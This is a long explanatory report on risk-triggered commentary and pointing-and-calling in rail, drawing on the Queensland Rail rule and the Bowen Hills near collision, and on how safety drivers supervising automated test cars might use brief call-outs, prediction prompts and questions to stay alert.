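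## Choosing when to speak and what to say: lessons from train drivers

A company could ask its safety drivers to say a few words at certain moments instead of talking throughout their shift. Some train drivers already do this, using a technique called risk-triggered commentary, though one Australian railway had problems when it made the technique compulsory.

### How risk-triggered commentary works

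Trains take so long to stop that drivers need a warning one signal in advance. A yellow light means the driver should expect the next signal to be red. That signal may be out of sight around a bend, so the driver has to remember the warning, sometimes through a stop at a station.

In 2005, Arriva Trains Wales was worried about drivers who left a platform on a yellow signal and then passed a red one. It asked the consultancy Halcrow for help, and the two developed risk-triggered commentary, according to Rail Technology Magazine's *Risk triggered commentary improves rail safety* (2007). Halcrow reasoned that short-term memory holds only about seven items, and for no more than about 18 seconds unless the person repeats them. A driver who keeps saying the warning aloud should therefore be less likely to forget it when distracted.

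A train driver needs no commentary at a green signal, but at a yellow one the driver names the signal and what follows from it. In *That's awkward! Surviving uncomfortable moments as a trainee driver*, Matthews, who was learning to drive freight trains in Britain, describes calls such as "Single yellow, red ahead". Great Western Railway teaches four steps, according to *Andy Long, Driver Competence Specialist, Great Western Railway*, an interview from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). The driver notices the risk, says it, acts on it and checks the result, then says it again as a reminder.

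Halcrow and Arriva tested draft instructions for a month with a cross-section of drivers. The resulting policy recommended commentary but did not require it. Drivers who didn't want to speak up could mutter the words or repeat them silently, and other essential tasks took priority. Trainees started commentary only near the end of their course, when they could already handle a train.

The trial tested whether the instructions were practical, but not whether drivers passed fewer red signals. The risk from passed signals had fallen by about 90% in five years, but Rail Technology Magazine attributes most of that fall to equipment that protects trains automatically.

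Train drivers seem to prefer deciding for themselves how often to repeat a warning. Sato and Bowler, in *Investigating an effective method of using Risk Triggered Commentary Driving*, had nine British train drivers try two methods in a simulator. In one, they said "next signal is red" every two seconds after passing a yellow signal, which at an ordinary 150 words a minute would have them talking about 80% of the time. In the other, which they preferred, they repeated it whenever they felt the need. These preferences come from a questionnaire and don't show which method would prevent more mistakes.

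A safety driver would seldom need to repeat a call. On a city street, a red light usually stays in view until the car reaches it, and the approach takes a few seconds. Repetition makes more sense for something that has gone out of sight but still matters, such as a temporary speed limit.

### Making it compulsory in Queensland

Queensland Rail, which runs Brisbane's suburban trains, introduced risk-triggered commentary in 2008–09 with Halcrow's help. It was voluntary at first, and drivers could choose their own words. After the number of trains passing red signals rose sharply in mid-2011, managers made commentary compulsory for suburban drivers. The company could not later produce any record that it had assessed the risks of this change or consulted anyone about it. This account comes from *Signal ME45 passed at danger involving suburban passenger train TP43* (2021), in which the Australian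 Transport Safety Bureau examined the rule after a near collision in 2018.

The cue to speak was an alarm in the cab, which sounds as the train approaches any signal that isn't green. From then until they had taken the necessary action, drivers had to keep saying aloud what the signal showed and what they were going to do. The written procedure stated that naming the signal was not enough. Drivers had to do this even with someone else in the cab.

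A working group at the company reviewed the rule in 2013. It found no empirical study of the technique on any railway, and no study from any industry that recommended or advised against requiring people to speak. It also noted that no other Australian passenger railway had made commentary compulsory. The human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, thought the technique was useful but opposed the requirement. The group also had a 2008 fact sheet from RSSB, who warned that commentary could overload or distract drivers, especially while they were learning it, and said drivers should stop commentating when busy.

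The group advised the company to strongly recommend commentary but stop requiring it. The training department's representatives replied that nobody had presented strong evidence against the requirement, and senior managers kept the requirement. But there was no strong evidence for it either, and the specialists had given a specific reason to expect harm.

Drivers and their trainers did not agree on the rule. In 2015, an internal audit found that drivers called the signal but did not always call the action. Two tutor drivers, who train and assess their colleagues, thought that speaking aloud was compulsory only when a second person was in the cab. They may have got this idea from the company's written test, where a model answer could give that impression.

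Most of the drivers and tutors the ATSB interviewed in 2018 made the opposite mistake, thinking they had to speak about every risk they noticed. Several believed that experienced drivers could do this silently. Some thought the rule prescribed exact phrases, while others thought the wording and order didn't matter. One recently qualified driver had trained for more than a year before learning that the rule covered only restrictive signals (those that aren't green).

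The same driver told investigators about a trainee who was so busy with the commentary and with "calling the road" (naming signals, track features and possible risks) that they forgot to stop at a platform. The story is second-hand, but it fits the laboratory evidence that live commentary can make people miss things.

### The near collision at Bowen Hills

On 10 January 2018, a driver who had qualified in 1983 took over a suburban train at Bowen Hills station in Brisbane. The driver had seen from the platform that the departure signal was yellow. But the seat dropped as the driver sat down, jarring their back, and they probably left without checking the signal again. On the bend after the station, they apparently saw a green signal for another track and mistook it for their own.

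The cab alarm sounded 79.5 metres before the correct signal, which was red. The driver pressed the button to acknowledge the alarm about a second later but did not remember doing so. The train passed the red signal 50 seconds after leaving the platform. A controller radioed the driver to stop, and the train came to rest 126 metres short of a junction that another passenger train had just cleared.

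The driver had not been using commentary and told investigators that they never did, even during assessments. But the company's records showed that the driver had attended the training in 2012 and used the technique correctly in practical assessments in 2013, 2014 and 2017.

The ATSB could not conclude that commentary would have prevented the incident. Saying "yellow, red ahead" at the platform might have prepared the driver for a red signal. But once the driver believed the next signal was green, they had no reason to keep talking.

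The choice of cue was also a problem. The alarm sounded the same for a red signal as for a yellow one, and drivers heard it so often in the crowded centre of the network that they could cancel it by habit. An alarm that drivers can silence without noticing it can't reliably prompt them to speak. A test car that chimed for every pedestrian would probably have the same problem within days.

After the incident, the driver had 11 coaching sessions. In the eighth, they kept forgetting the order of the commentary, became confused and frustrated, and were "almost past the signal" by the time they finished. In the last session, they used commentary without prompting but still began too slowly. The instructor judged them not competent, and they chose to become a trainee guard. They had also been breaking other rules, including those on speed, so the commentary was only part of the difficulty.

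The required wording left little time. One of Queensland Rail's sample phrases for a yellow signal has 14 fixed words, and the driver must add the signal's location and a target speed, for a total of at least 17 words. These take about seven seconds to say. A train at 30 km/h covers the 79.5 metres from the alarm to the signal in about 9.5 seconds, but at 60 km/h it would pass a signal at that distance before the driver had finished speaking.

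The ATSB still thought commentary could help many drivers in many situations, but concluded that Queensland Rail had not given trainers, assessors and drivers enough support to get the benefits and limit the risks. The company had not openly acknowledged that speaking could sometimes increase the risk, and it had no good way to tell how often drivers spoke when alone.

Queensland Rail revised the rule in 2020. It simplified some phrases and made an example video, but it also added cues, including level crossings and temporary speed limits. The ATSB's *Implementation of risk triggered commentary driving (RTCD)* records that investigators were satisfied with the changes overall but were still concerned about making commentary compulsory in all situations.

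### Saying it aloud or thinking it

British guidance still presents commentary as a technique drivers can use, and RSSB's *Risk Triggered Commentary* (2023) describes it as a way to stay focused and anticipate risks. But opinion of silent commentary has become less favourable since 2005. In *Reduce the risk with risk-triggered commentary*, written for East Midlands Railway, Lavelle says that saying the words in your head is just thinking, and that distraction can easily make you lose a thought. He recommends speaking aloud, adding a hand gesture where it suits the situation, and building the habit gradually.

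His company reviewed five years of passed red signals and a year of incidents involving automatic protection equipment. In about 70% of these cases, the driver had failed to perceive the information correctly. Drivers often said afterwards that they normally used commentary but were not using it at the critical moment, or had done it only in their heads. This could mean that speaking aloud protects drivers, but it could also mean that they stop speaking when they are distracted or busy.

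The best evidence on speaking aloud comes from Japan, where railway workers point at a signal or instrument and call out its state. The Japan Times traces the practice to Yasoichi Hori, a steam-train driver in the early 1900s who was said to be losing his sight and called out the signals for his fireman to confirm. The calls were in a railway manual by 1913, and the pointing probably came after 1925.

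In 1994, Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested the method in a laboratory. Haga (2017), in *How can psychology contribute to safety?*, who ran the experiment, explains that people saw coloured circles and had to press the matching button as quickly and accurately as they could. He randomly assigned them to point and call before pressing, only point, only call, or do neither. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare gives the error rates:

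| Before pressing the button | Errors per 100 actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 |
| Calling only | 1.00 |
| Pointing only | 0.75 |
| Pointing and calling | 0.38 |

Pointing and calling together cut errors by 84%, and response times did not differ significantly between the groups. However, calling alone had no statistically significant effect, according to Haga. Safety drivers may have to keep their hands just above the steering wheel, where they can't easily point, and the 84% figure doesn't apply to a procedure that uses only speech.

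A later experiment, *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* (2013), tested a harder kind of decision. Twenty people judged pairs of digits by one of three rules, and a cue just beforehand showed which rule to use. When the rule kept changing, they responded faster if they pointed at the cue and called it out, but they were no more accurate and found the task equally demanding. Pointing and calling also affected how long they took to prepare, so they did not necessarily finish sooner overall.

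The researchers suggest that the method is most useful when a signal requires people to choose among memorised responses. A yellow railway signal does this, because the driver has to recall the right speed and look for the next signal. A traffic light requires a simpler choice of the same kind.

### Confirming a signal and searching for a hazard

When train drivers call a signal, they usually know where it is, what it can show and what each colour requires, so they are confirming something they expected to find. A safety driver looking for hazards doesn't know where the next one will be or what form it will take, and may not recognise it as a hazard at first. Speaking can help train drivers check signals without helping safety drivers find hazards.

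In an eye-tracking experiment, 20 students judged whether two shapes shown one after the other were the same (Haga, 2007, *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement*). Half of them pointed at every shape. Their eyes reached the first shape 95.7% of the time, compared with 75.2% for those who didn't point, and they looked at it for longer.

In the last trial, the first shape was a triangle with a small gap at one corner, which nobody had warned the students about. Three of the ten who pointed noticed the gap, compared with two of the ten who didn't point. Pointing had made students look in the right place more reliably, but it didn't clearly help them notice something unexpected. With only ten people in each group and one surprise, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

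Pointing did not help consistently with a simple search either. In *Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names*, Mitobe and Higuchi (2016) asked 16 people to decide as fast as they could whether a particular drug was among four names. Pointing made them look at each name for longer, but it reduced errors only when exactly one of the other names was similar to the target. These people knew which name they were looking for, whereas a safety driver may have to spot a mattress in the road or a child's foot under a parked van without knowing to look for it.

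Calling can't correct a mistake about what the driver is looking at, either. The driver at Bowen Hills could have called "green" and believed it. Sato and Bowler found that train drivers thought pointing was more useful where several signals were in view, perhaps because it makes them pick one out, but pointing had a small effect in the simulator.

Some of a safety driver's work does involve confirming known items, such as whether the automation is on, what colour a traffic light is, whether anyone is waiting at a marked crossing, or whether the car has moved over for roadworks the crew discussed before the trip. These are the best candidates for a short call. An instruction to "call out hazards" would make the driver search, judge and find words all at once, which is much closer to police commentary.

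### An illustrative call-out rule

The table gives an example rule for safety drivers on streets with a 30 mph limit. Nobody has tested it, and a company would have to adapt it to its own car and routes.

| Part of the rule | Illustration |
|---|---|
| When to speak | A red light or stop sign ahead; a person waiting at a marked crossing; a blocked lane; the automation switching on or off |
| Word order | What is there, then what the car must do: "red light, stop"; "crossing, give way"; "lane blocked, slow". For the automation, just "automation on" or "automation off" |
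| Maximum length | Three words, spoken once |
| When to stay silent | Less than five seconds from the hazard; while the car is turning or merging; when the car does anything unexpected; whenever speaking would get in the way |
| Takeover | Brake or steer first, and speak only once the car is under control |

The driver can see the cues on the road or get them from the car's controls, so they don't depend on another alarm. Each call about the road includes an action because Queensland's train drivers tended to leave it out. A driver who says only "red light" could think that was enough, even if the car failed to slow down. Naming the action reminds the driver to check that the car is doing it.

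The three-word limit is based on how long a call takes to say. At 150 words a minute, a three-word call takes 1.2 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 16 metres in that time. A 12-word call, such as "traffic light ahead is red, so the car should be slowing down", takes 4.8 seconds, and the car travels 64 metres.

Suppose the driver starts to speak five seconds before reaching a red light, when the car is 67 metres away. After a three-word call, 51 metres remain, and the car needs about 45 to stop gently. After the 12-word call, the car is less than three metres from the light. The driver can still watch while talking, but the longer call lasts the whole time they should be judging whether the car has begun to brake.

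The five-second limit works only at about 30 mph. At 45 mph, a gentle stop takes about 100 metres, so the driver would have to start a three-word call about seven seconds before reaching the hazard. Few people can judge these times accurately while driving. An instructor could use lamp posts or road markings to show drivers what five and seven seconds look like on their route.

Even a three-word call-out takes too long in an emergency. A driver braking firmly at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop. If that driver could just avoid a pedestrian by braking at once, but said "pedestrian, stop car" first, the car would travel 16 metres during the call and hit the pedestrian still at 30 mph. The driver must therefore take over before saying anything, so the rule does not cover the most dangerous hazards, such as a child running into the road, when the driver should already be braking.

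Even with one call every minute, the rule would have the driver speaking for only 2% of a shift. But calls would be most frequent on busy streets and rare on an empty motorway, where a bored driver might need help most. There is better evidence for countering boredom with occasional spoken questions, like those Mishler and Chen used, and a company could use both the calls and the questions.

Safety drivers should help write the list of cues. In *Investigating the formal countermeasures and informal strategies used to mitigate SPAD risk*, researchers asked 28 train drivers at eight organisations in Australia and New Zealand how they avoided passing red signals. The drivers did not think all the official measures worked, and they had developed their own strategies, some of which did not reduce the basic risk. Safety drivers may know which cues are useful and which would just make them talk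 at every junction, but a company should check their suggestions as carefully as its own.

### Signs that the rule is failing

RSSB's 2008 fact sheet warned that drivers may start to recite the phrases without thinking. An experiment on pointing and calling suggests how this might begin. *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響* (Kajita, 2017) found that the technique still reduced errors when people were short of time, but they may have rushed the actions and seemed to pay little attention to the pointing itself. A safety driver on a fixed test loop could easily fall into this habit. An obvious sign would be saying "red light, stop" after the light has turned green. A subtler sign would be always making a call at the same lamp post, whatever the traffic is doing. Changing the route might help, as might dropping any cue that rarely requires a decision.

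Late calls are easier to measure. If the car records sound along with its speed and position, staff can work out how far the car was from the light when the driver began to speak and when they finished. A driver who often starts inside the five-second limit may be overloaded or struggling to remember the words. The company should then shorten the phrase or remove the cue. Telling the driver to talk faster would repeat the mistake in Queensland, where coaching continued for 11 sessions with a script that left almost no time to spare.

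Some drivers will make the calls only when someone is watching. In *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, Hamaguchi (2021) observed 70 tasks that required pointing and calling on a construction site in Osaka and never saw workers do it. Embarrassment may be part of the reason. The Japan Times reports that even Japanese companies have to work hard to get employees past it, and Matthews found it daunting at first to call out signals with another person beside her. She soon got used to it and caught herself saying "red ahead" in her own car.

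A safety driver's employer can more easily check than Queensland Rail could whether drivers make the calls on ordinary shifts, by comparing recordings of those shifts with recordings of assessed drives. Drivers should know that the microphone is on. The ATSB also suggests an anonymous survey, which could show whether drivers skip the calls because they forget, feel silly or find them distracting. If drivers find the calls distracting, stricter enforcement could make their driving worse. Disciplining drivers for missed calls would also push them to speak when the rule requires silence.

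## Asking drivers to predict what the car will do

A driver can call out "lane blocked, slow" in good time and then wait for the car to slow down. In a Swedish experiment, more than a quarter of the participants ran into an obstacle in plain view, and nearly all of them had expected the car to deal with it. A prediction prompt is meant to shorten this wait by having the driver say what the car should do and by when, so that they notice sooner if it doesn't.

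### Watching the obstacle and waiting

Victor and colleagues ran the Swedish experiment on a test track near Gothenburg and published it as *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used the video to time each participant's actions.

Each of the 76 participants supervised a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was controlling it. For half an hour, it followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The researchers had told participants to watch the road throughout and to intervene for hazards such as potholes and objects in the lane. Most participants had also had classroom training. If participants looked away for too long or too often, the dashboard displayed an instruction to pay attention.

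The car then came over a crest, with an object in its lane 206 metres ahead. The object was a rubbish bag for some participants and an inflatable car for others. Participants could see it for about three seconds before the vehicle in front hid it. About five seconds later, that vehicle swerved out of the lane, leaving the participant roughly 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 participants hit the object.

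All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Having to hold the steering wheel didn't help either, as nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. About half of those who crashed never started to steer, and none of them braked.

Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. All of them also reported high trust in its ability to handle the object. People with high and low trust noticed the object at about the same time, typically showing surprise between seven and eight seconds before reaching it. But those with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust only 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

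Participants rated their trust after the event, so a person who had just hit a rubbish bag may have remembered trusting the car more than they really did. Most of those who crashed had also spent less time looking at the road during the previous half hour, so expecting the car to act was probably not the only reason they crashed.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found a similar delay. Drivers made their first useful manoeuvre significantly later with Level 2 (partial) automation on than when driving manually, and they were closer to a collision by then. Automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazard. The only significant difference in first looks involved a pedestrian who did not step out, and the researchers suspect it was due to chance.

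Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what the driver expects to see. An obstacle appears to grow as the car approaches, and a driver who thinks the car is about to brake waits until the obstacle looks larger before acting. They cite an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car for traffic ahead, failed without warning. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to think the car would brake.

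Safety drivers have more training than these participants and know that a prototype makes mistakes, but they could easily wait as well. They may have watched the same car stop correctly for hundreds of parked vans, and some employers tell them to give it a chance to respond.

### How a prediction prompt works

The people who crashed in Sweden had already predicted that the car would avoid the object. Just asking a driver what the car will do might therefore achieve nothing, or even strengthen a mistaken expectation. The driver instead needs to say what the car *should* do and by what point, such as the bollard in the police commentary adapted for safety drivers.

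Suppose a test car is travelling at 40 mph and a van has stopped in its lane 150 metres ahead. To stop gently, the car has to start braking at a lamp post about 80 metres before the van. The driver says, "Van, slow by lamp post." Saying this takes about two seconds, which leaves nearly two more before the car reaches the lamp post. If the car isn't slowing by then, the driver brakes, and otherwise keeps watching.

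The table shows why the deadline matters. It assumes that the driver needs one second to get the brakes on after deciding to act.

| When the driver decides to brake | Distance to the van when the brakes come on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the lamp post | 62 metres | Moderate braking stops the car 5 metres from the van |
| 2 seconds later | 26 metres | Firm braking stops the car less than 4 metres from the van |
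| 2.5 seconds later | 17 metres | Even with firm braking, the car hits the van at nearly 20 mph |

A driver who has not chosen a point could easily spend those 2.5 seconds wondering whether the car has detected the van, whether it will brake late, and whether taking over would spoil the test.

The prediction has to allow for everything the car could safely do. If there is room to overtake the van, the car might reasonably pull out instead of slowing, and a driver who predicted only braking might take over unnecessarily. "Slow or pull out by lamp post" would be better, though it takes longer to say.

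A mismatch between the driver's prediction and what the car does doesn't always call for a takeover. If the car slows much earlier than predicted, it may have detected something the driver has missed, or it may be braking for a shadow. The driver should check the road ahead and the mirrors before deciding whether to take over. The clear cue to take over is the car reaching the chosen point without responding safely to the hazard. Drivers should take over sooner if something else goes wrong first, such as the car speeding up.

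Experienced drivers may already do much of this silently. In ordinary cars, they are more likely than novices to predict changes in traffic and respond in advance, according to Dengbo He's doctoral thesis (2020). The prompt may help them mainly by setting a deadline for the prediction. It could also have a drawback, since Young and colleagues suspected that their trained commentators were slower because they were making predictions. A single prediction about a van should demand less than predicting continuously, but it would still be best to make it early, while the van is far away.

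### What questions about the road have achieved

The closest experiments asked drivers questions about their surroundings but didn't ask them to set a deadline for the car. *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (Shipman, 2025) describes two of these, which Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng ran at North Carolina State University. In each, 24 participants made six drives in a simulated partially automated car and had to take over at some point in every drive.

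On some drives, the car beeped and displayed a question about driving, such as whether the speed limit was still 55 miles per hour or whether the vehicle behind was at a safe distance. On others, it asked about everyday matters, such as whether the driver had eaten breakfast. The remaining drives had no questions. The car notified the driver when it was time to take over on only some of the drives. In the first experiment, the questions came about once a minute, according to Bai's own summary, *Driving engagement in partially automated driving*.

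Participants in the first experiment were free to use their phones or chat. They took over most promptly when answering questions about driving. These questions also reduced crashes and the time participants spent on other activities. Even everyday questions led to better takeovers than no questions.

In the second experiment, participants could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones. They took over less well in every condition, and the questions made almost no difference. With 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the result is still discouraging for the use of prompts to regain a driver's full attention. The driver in Tempe was watching a television show, which is probably closer to solving anagrams for money than to glancing at a phone. Prompts are therefore not a substitute for an enforced phone ban.

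The first experiment seems to contradict Mishler and Chen, whose students detected more hazards when they answered general-knowledge questions but not when they answered questions about the road. The results may differ because Bai and Feng's participants could spend the drive on their phones, so a question about traffic gave them a reason to look up. Mishler and Chen's students were already watching the road, and the questions drew their eyes to the wrong side of it. A safety driver who follows the rules is more like those students, so a question about the road should concern the part that matters most at that moment, usually the car's own path.

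A written question also makes the driver look at a screen, so a company should have it spoken instead.

### A quiz about the surroundings

In *Preventing the risks of monotony related fatigue while driving through gamification*, Bier, Emele and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany tested a quiz on a much longer drive. They had 31 people drive a simulator along 235 kilometres of motorway on three separate days, once alone, once with a passenger who followed a script, and once with the quiz.

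The quiz ran for about five minutes at a time, with gaps of about ten minutes. Each session began with a one-minute game in which drivers scored points for keeping accurately to their lane, speed or following distance. They then answered three spoken questions about their surroundings, such as how far away the car in front was. The questions came from a set of only 11, and the researchers hoped drivers would notice the repetition and start looking for the answers. The driver with the best score won a €50 voucher.

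| Measure | Alone | With the quiz | With a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sleepiness on a nine-point scale | Up 2.23 | Up 1.35 | Down 0.35 |
| Out-of-place road signs recognised afterwards, out of 3 | 2.42 | 2.84 | 2.03 |
| Reaction time to a wild boar in the road | 1.95 seconds | 2.04 seconds | 1.82 seconds |
| Drivers who hit the boar | 30% | 37% | 30% |

The quiz made drivers less sleepy than driving alone did, and they recognised more of the odd signs, such as one warning of koalas. People who had chatted with a passenger about hobbies and holidays recognised the fewest. This fits Chan and Atchley's finding that drivers remembered fewer billboards while doing an unrelated word task. People seem to remember their surroundings better when they talk about them and worse when they talk about something else.

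But the quiz did not make people react faster to the boar, which ran out 120 metres ahead near the end of every drive. None of the differences in reaction times or collisions was statistically significant. One boar per drive is a weak test, and anyone on their second or third drive may have been expecting it. Still, the result suggests we shouldn't assume that a driver who can answer questions about the scene will also brake sooner. The participants were also driving manually, so they didn't have to decide whether the car would brake for them.

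### Voice assistants

A voice assistant can draw attention to the road without asking a formal question. Mahajan, Large and colleagues tested one with 24 people in a simulator at the University of Nottingham (*Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*). Each person made one drive with the assistant and one without it. The assistant occasionally talked to them about the traffic and the road. The car was conditionally automated, so it issued a takeover request near the end.

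With the assistant, participants were more alert and looked more often at the road, the traffic signals and roadside objects before the takeover. Using a statistical model of takeover times, Mahajan and colleagues estimated that the assistant made a timely takeover 39% more likely. However, the car told participants when to take over, and the researchers chose a routine situation over an emergency. The study is therefore better evidence of how ready people were to drive than of whether they would have noticed the car making a mistake.

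The researchers also thought the assistant should not talk about traffic at the moment of takeover, because this might distract the driver. The topic of conversation matters too. They describe an earlier study by Saxby and colleagues in which drivers had 30-second phone conversations about their experience of a traffic collision. The topic upset the drivers, and they drove worse after taking over.

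Newer assistants use large language models, which can hold an open-ended conversation. *ELI* describes one designed to help a driver and an automated car work as a team. A model like this could generate a new question for each situation, so drivers would be less likely to memorise the questions, as they could in Darmstadt. It could also interpret answers in the driver's own words, for example by checking whether "it should hang back until the bus goes" means the same as "wait behind the bus". But it might draw the driver into a longer conversation, when a safety driver needs only one question and a few words in reply.

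### Who should ask the question

The simplest arrangement is for drivers to prompt themselves. They can choose a moment when they have attention to spare, and they don't have to listen to anyone before answering. But a driver who has started to daydream will probably forget to do it. Self-prompting is therefore best for hazards that a driver is likely to notice, such as a queue of traffic or a red light, where the danger is that the driver will wait too long for the car to respond.

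A colleague in the passenger seat can interrupt a daydream by asking the driver what the car will do next, and can save the question for later if the car is approaching a difficult junction. If the driver says that the car should slow by the lamp post, the colleague can check whether it does. This works only if the colleague is looking at the road, so the person logging data on a laptop is a poor choice. A company also has to decide how the colleague should respond to a wrong answer. A short correction, such as "sooner", is safer than a discussion.

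The vehicle can question a driver who has no colleague to do so, without lapses caused by boredom or forgetfulness. It can combine sensor data with its planned actions, and withhold questions during a turn. Bier and colleagues recommend connecting any such system to the car's sensors so that it can stop interacting with the driver in critical traffic.

The car can ask only about what it has detected. If it has missed a pedestrian, it may treat the road as empty and choose that moment to ask a question. A question such as "What should I do about the van?" also shows the driver that the car has detected the van. After many such questions, drivers might reasonably stop worrying about the hazards the car mentions. They might also search less for those it doesn't mention, which are the most likely to cause a crash.

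A neutral question such as "What should happen next?" avoids giving this information away and makes the driver look for whatever matters, whether or not the car has detected it. The car could ask it at irregular intervals on quiet stretches of road, and drivers could ask it themselves elsewhere.

### When the car announces its plans

Some cars could make the comparison easier by showing the driver what they are about to do. In the van example, a driver who knows only what the car is doing now has to wait until the lamp post to find out whether it will slow. If the car shows that it plans to continue at 40 mph, the driver can see the problem a few seconds earlier. *ELI* reviews earlier displays built for this purpose, which show the obstacles the car has detected or the other paths it could take.

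A driver who always hears the car's plan may stop making predictions. An announcement such as "slowing for van" is reassuring, and after a few hundred correct ones, drivers may listen for announcements instead of looking for vans. The car also can't announce something it hasn't detected, so the driver would have to notice that an announcement was missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong one.

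Announcements can also increase trust. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, 30 people used a simulated conditionally automated car with two spoken agents. One told them what was coming and gave more detail if they asked, while the other also explained the reason straight away. People relied more on the car when the agents were reliable and transparent. This might be good for a customer who is too nervous to use a safe car, but it could be harmful for a safety driver, because the drivers who crashed in Sweden all trusted the car.

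A driver who predicts what the car will do before learning its plan still has to think, and also gets feedback. Cantwell and colleagues used the same order in part of their commentary training, where learners spoke before hearing the expert. There is often too little time for both steps on the road, so a company could use the method mainly in training, with recordings from its own cars. During test drives, a silent display of the planned path would be less intrusive than a voice, provided the driver can see it without looking away from the road.

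The car can also keep a record of its plans without telling the driver anything. *A review of CAV safety benchmarking* (Reed, Balcombe and colleagues, 2021), published by BSI, proposes this under the name "Digital Commentary Driving", after the police technique. The car records the objects it has detected, their predicted movement, its own planned path and speed, and its confidence level. Reed and colleagues expect this to produce about a megabyte of data per hour. That is more than 50 times as much information as a person could convey by talking for the whole hour, at the rate of 39 bits per second they give for human speech.

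The proposal is meant to help regulators judge whether a car drives safely. Reed told MotorPro, in *How do we keep AVs safe on the road?*, that companies would have to share the data only with an authorised regulator. But a company could use a similar record to give its own safety drivers feedback. Suppose a driver said "slow by lamp post" and then took over. The record might show that the car had mistaken the stopped van for moving traffic, in which case the driver was right to act. Or it might show that the car was about to brake ten metres further on, in which case the driver and the engineers could discuss whether that difference was acceptable. Safety drivers rarely learn what would have happened if they had waited, and such a record would often give them a good idea.

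### How often to ask, and what to do about bad questions

The experiments used very different question rates. Over two hours, the longest stretch the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests between breaks, Bai and Feng's drivers would have answered about 120 questions, Bier and colleagues' drivers about 24 (in groups of three), and Mishler and Chen's students about 21.

Participants in Bier and colleagues' study said the ten-minute gaps were too long. They were driving on a dull motorway and competing for a prize, so they may have welcomed questions more than a safety driver would six months into the job. A company could reasonably start with one question every five or six minutes on quiet roads and none on busy streets, then adjust the rate for each route. It should vary the interval, because a driver who knows the next question is five minutes away can stop paying attention until then.

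People differ in how much prompting they will tolerate. In a study reported by Stevens News, from the Stevens Institute of Technology, three voice agents started conversations with drivers. One only offered to adjust things for the driver, and the other two also made small talk. Drivers liked the first much less. Less experienced drivers, who were generally younger, responded much more favourably to the agents than experienced ones did. Safety drivers are usually experienced, so some of them will probably dislike being questioned by their car. Some of Bai and Feng's participants preferred the everyday questions because these entertained them or helped them stay awake, which is a reason to let drivers choose the type of question on an empty road.

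Annoyance affects safety if it makes drivers answer without thinking. A driver who replies "slow down" to every question just to stop the voice will often be right. Asking for a place as well as an action makes it harder to be right without thinking. Drivers should also be able to skip a question, as they can at Waymo, so that they don't feel they have to answer while a cyclist is wobbling in front of the car.

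Some questions will be based on errors, such as a shadow detected as a stopped vehicle or a speed limit that changed last week. The driver then wastes time searching for something that isn't there, and may take the next question less seriously. A leading question such as "Will the car stop for the lorry?" can do more harm, because it directs the driver's eyes to the lorry even if a child is about to step out on the other side.

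If the software asks about something that isn't there, the driver's best reply is a short one, such as "no van", and the software should then drop the subject. If the car records the reply, engineers learn about the false detection without the driver having to look at a screen to report it.

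## Testing whether a call-out procedure works

Railways adopted commentary without strong evidence that it prevents mistakes, and its use is still spreading. In March 2026, New Zealand's transport accident investigator recommended that KiwiRail teach its train crews risk-triggered commentary and ensure that they use it in practice (TAIC, 2026). A company that wants its safety drivers to make call-outs could test the procedure first.

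### Lessons from a trial with train drivers

A company could adapt the trial in *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* (Robinson, Waters and colleagues, 2015). Nine professional train drivers each made two drives of about two hours in a simulator, at 30 mph and without station stops. On one drive, an experimenter asked a short question every mile about the track, the cab instruments or a possible emergency, 45 questions in all. Some drivers had the questions on their first drive and others on their second, so that practice would not favour either condition.

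The questions made the drivers feel more active and alert. Their average score on a checklist of words such as "active" and "alert" was 5.2 after the drive with questions and 1.7 after the drive without them. But the questions did not improve how well the drivers kept to the speed limit or noticed staged events, such as track workers beside the line or a warning tone that failed to sound.

The trial had little chance of finding a difference in performance. All nine drivers noticed the most serious event, a level crossing with its barriers up, and two of the three track workers were seen by every driver on both drives. Drivers missed many of the silent warnings whether or not they were asked questions. The level crossing was on a long straight, so response times may have depended on how well each driver could make out a few distant pixels. Most drivers were also new to the route, which may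 have kept them alert.

Nine people are also too few. Even if each driver's response times had differed between the two drives by a fairly typical amount (a standard deviation of one second), the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about a second or more.

### Staging the car's failures

A trial should compare silence, triggered call-outs and continuous commentary. The participants should be working safety drivers, each supervising for a full two-hour stretch between breaks. A shorter drive would give boredom little time to develop and so would favour silence. All of them should get the same amount of hazard training beforehand, and those who will speak should practise until they are fluent.

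On a closed track with soft obstacles, or in a simulator, the car would drive well most of the time but occasionally fail to respond to something. The table gives examples.

| Staged event | What the car does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A van has stopped in the lane, in plain view | Keeps its speed | Whether the driver waits too long for the car to act |
| A traffic light is red | Keeps its speed | Whether a call-out helps when the driver knows where to look |
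| A dummy pedestrian steps out just after the cue for a call-out | Keeps its speed | Whether speaking delays the driver |
| A queue of traffic has stopped ahead | Brakes later than usual, but safely | Whether the driver takes over unnecessarily |

The pedestrian event should be timed to coincide with a call-out, because call-outs are so brief that a failure at a random moment would almost never occur while a driver was talking. The same pedestrian should step out at the same place for the silent drivers and for those giving continuous commentary.

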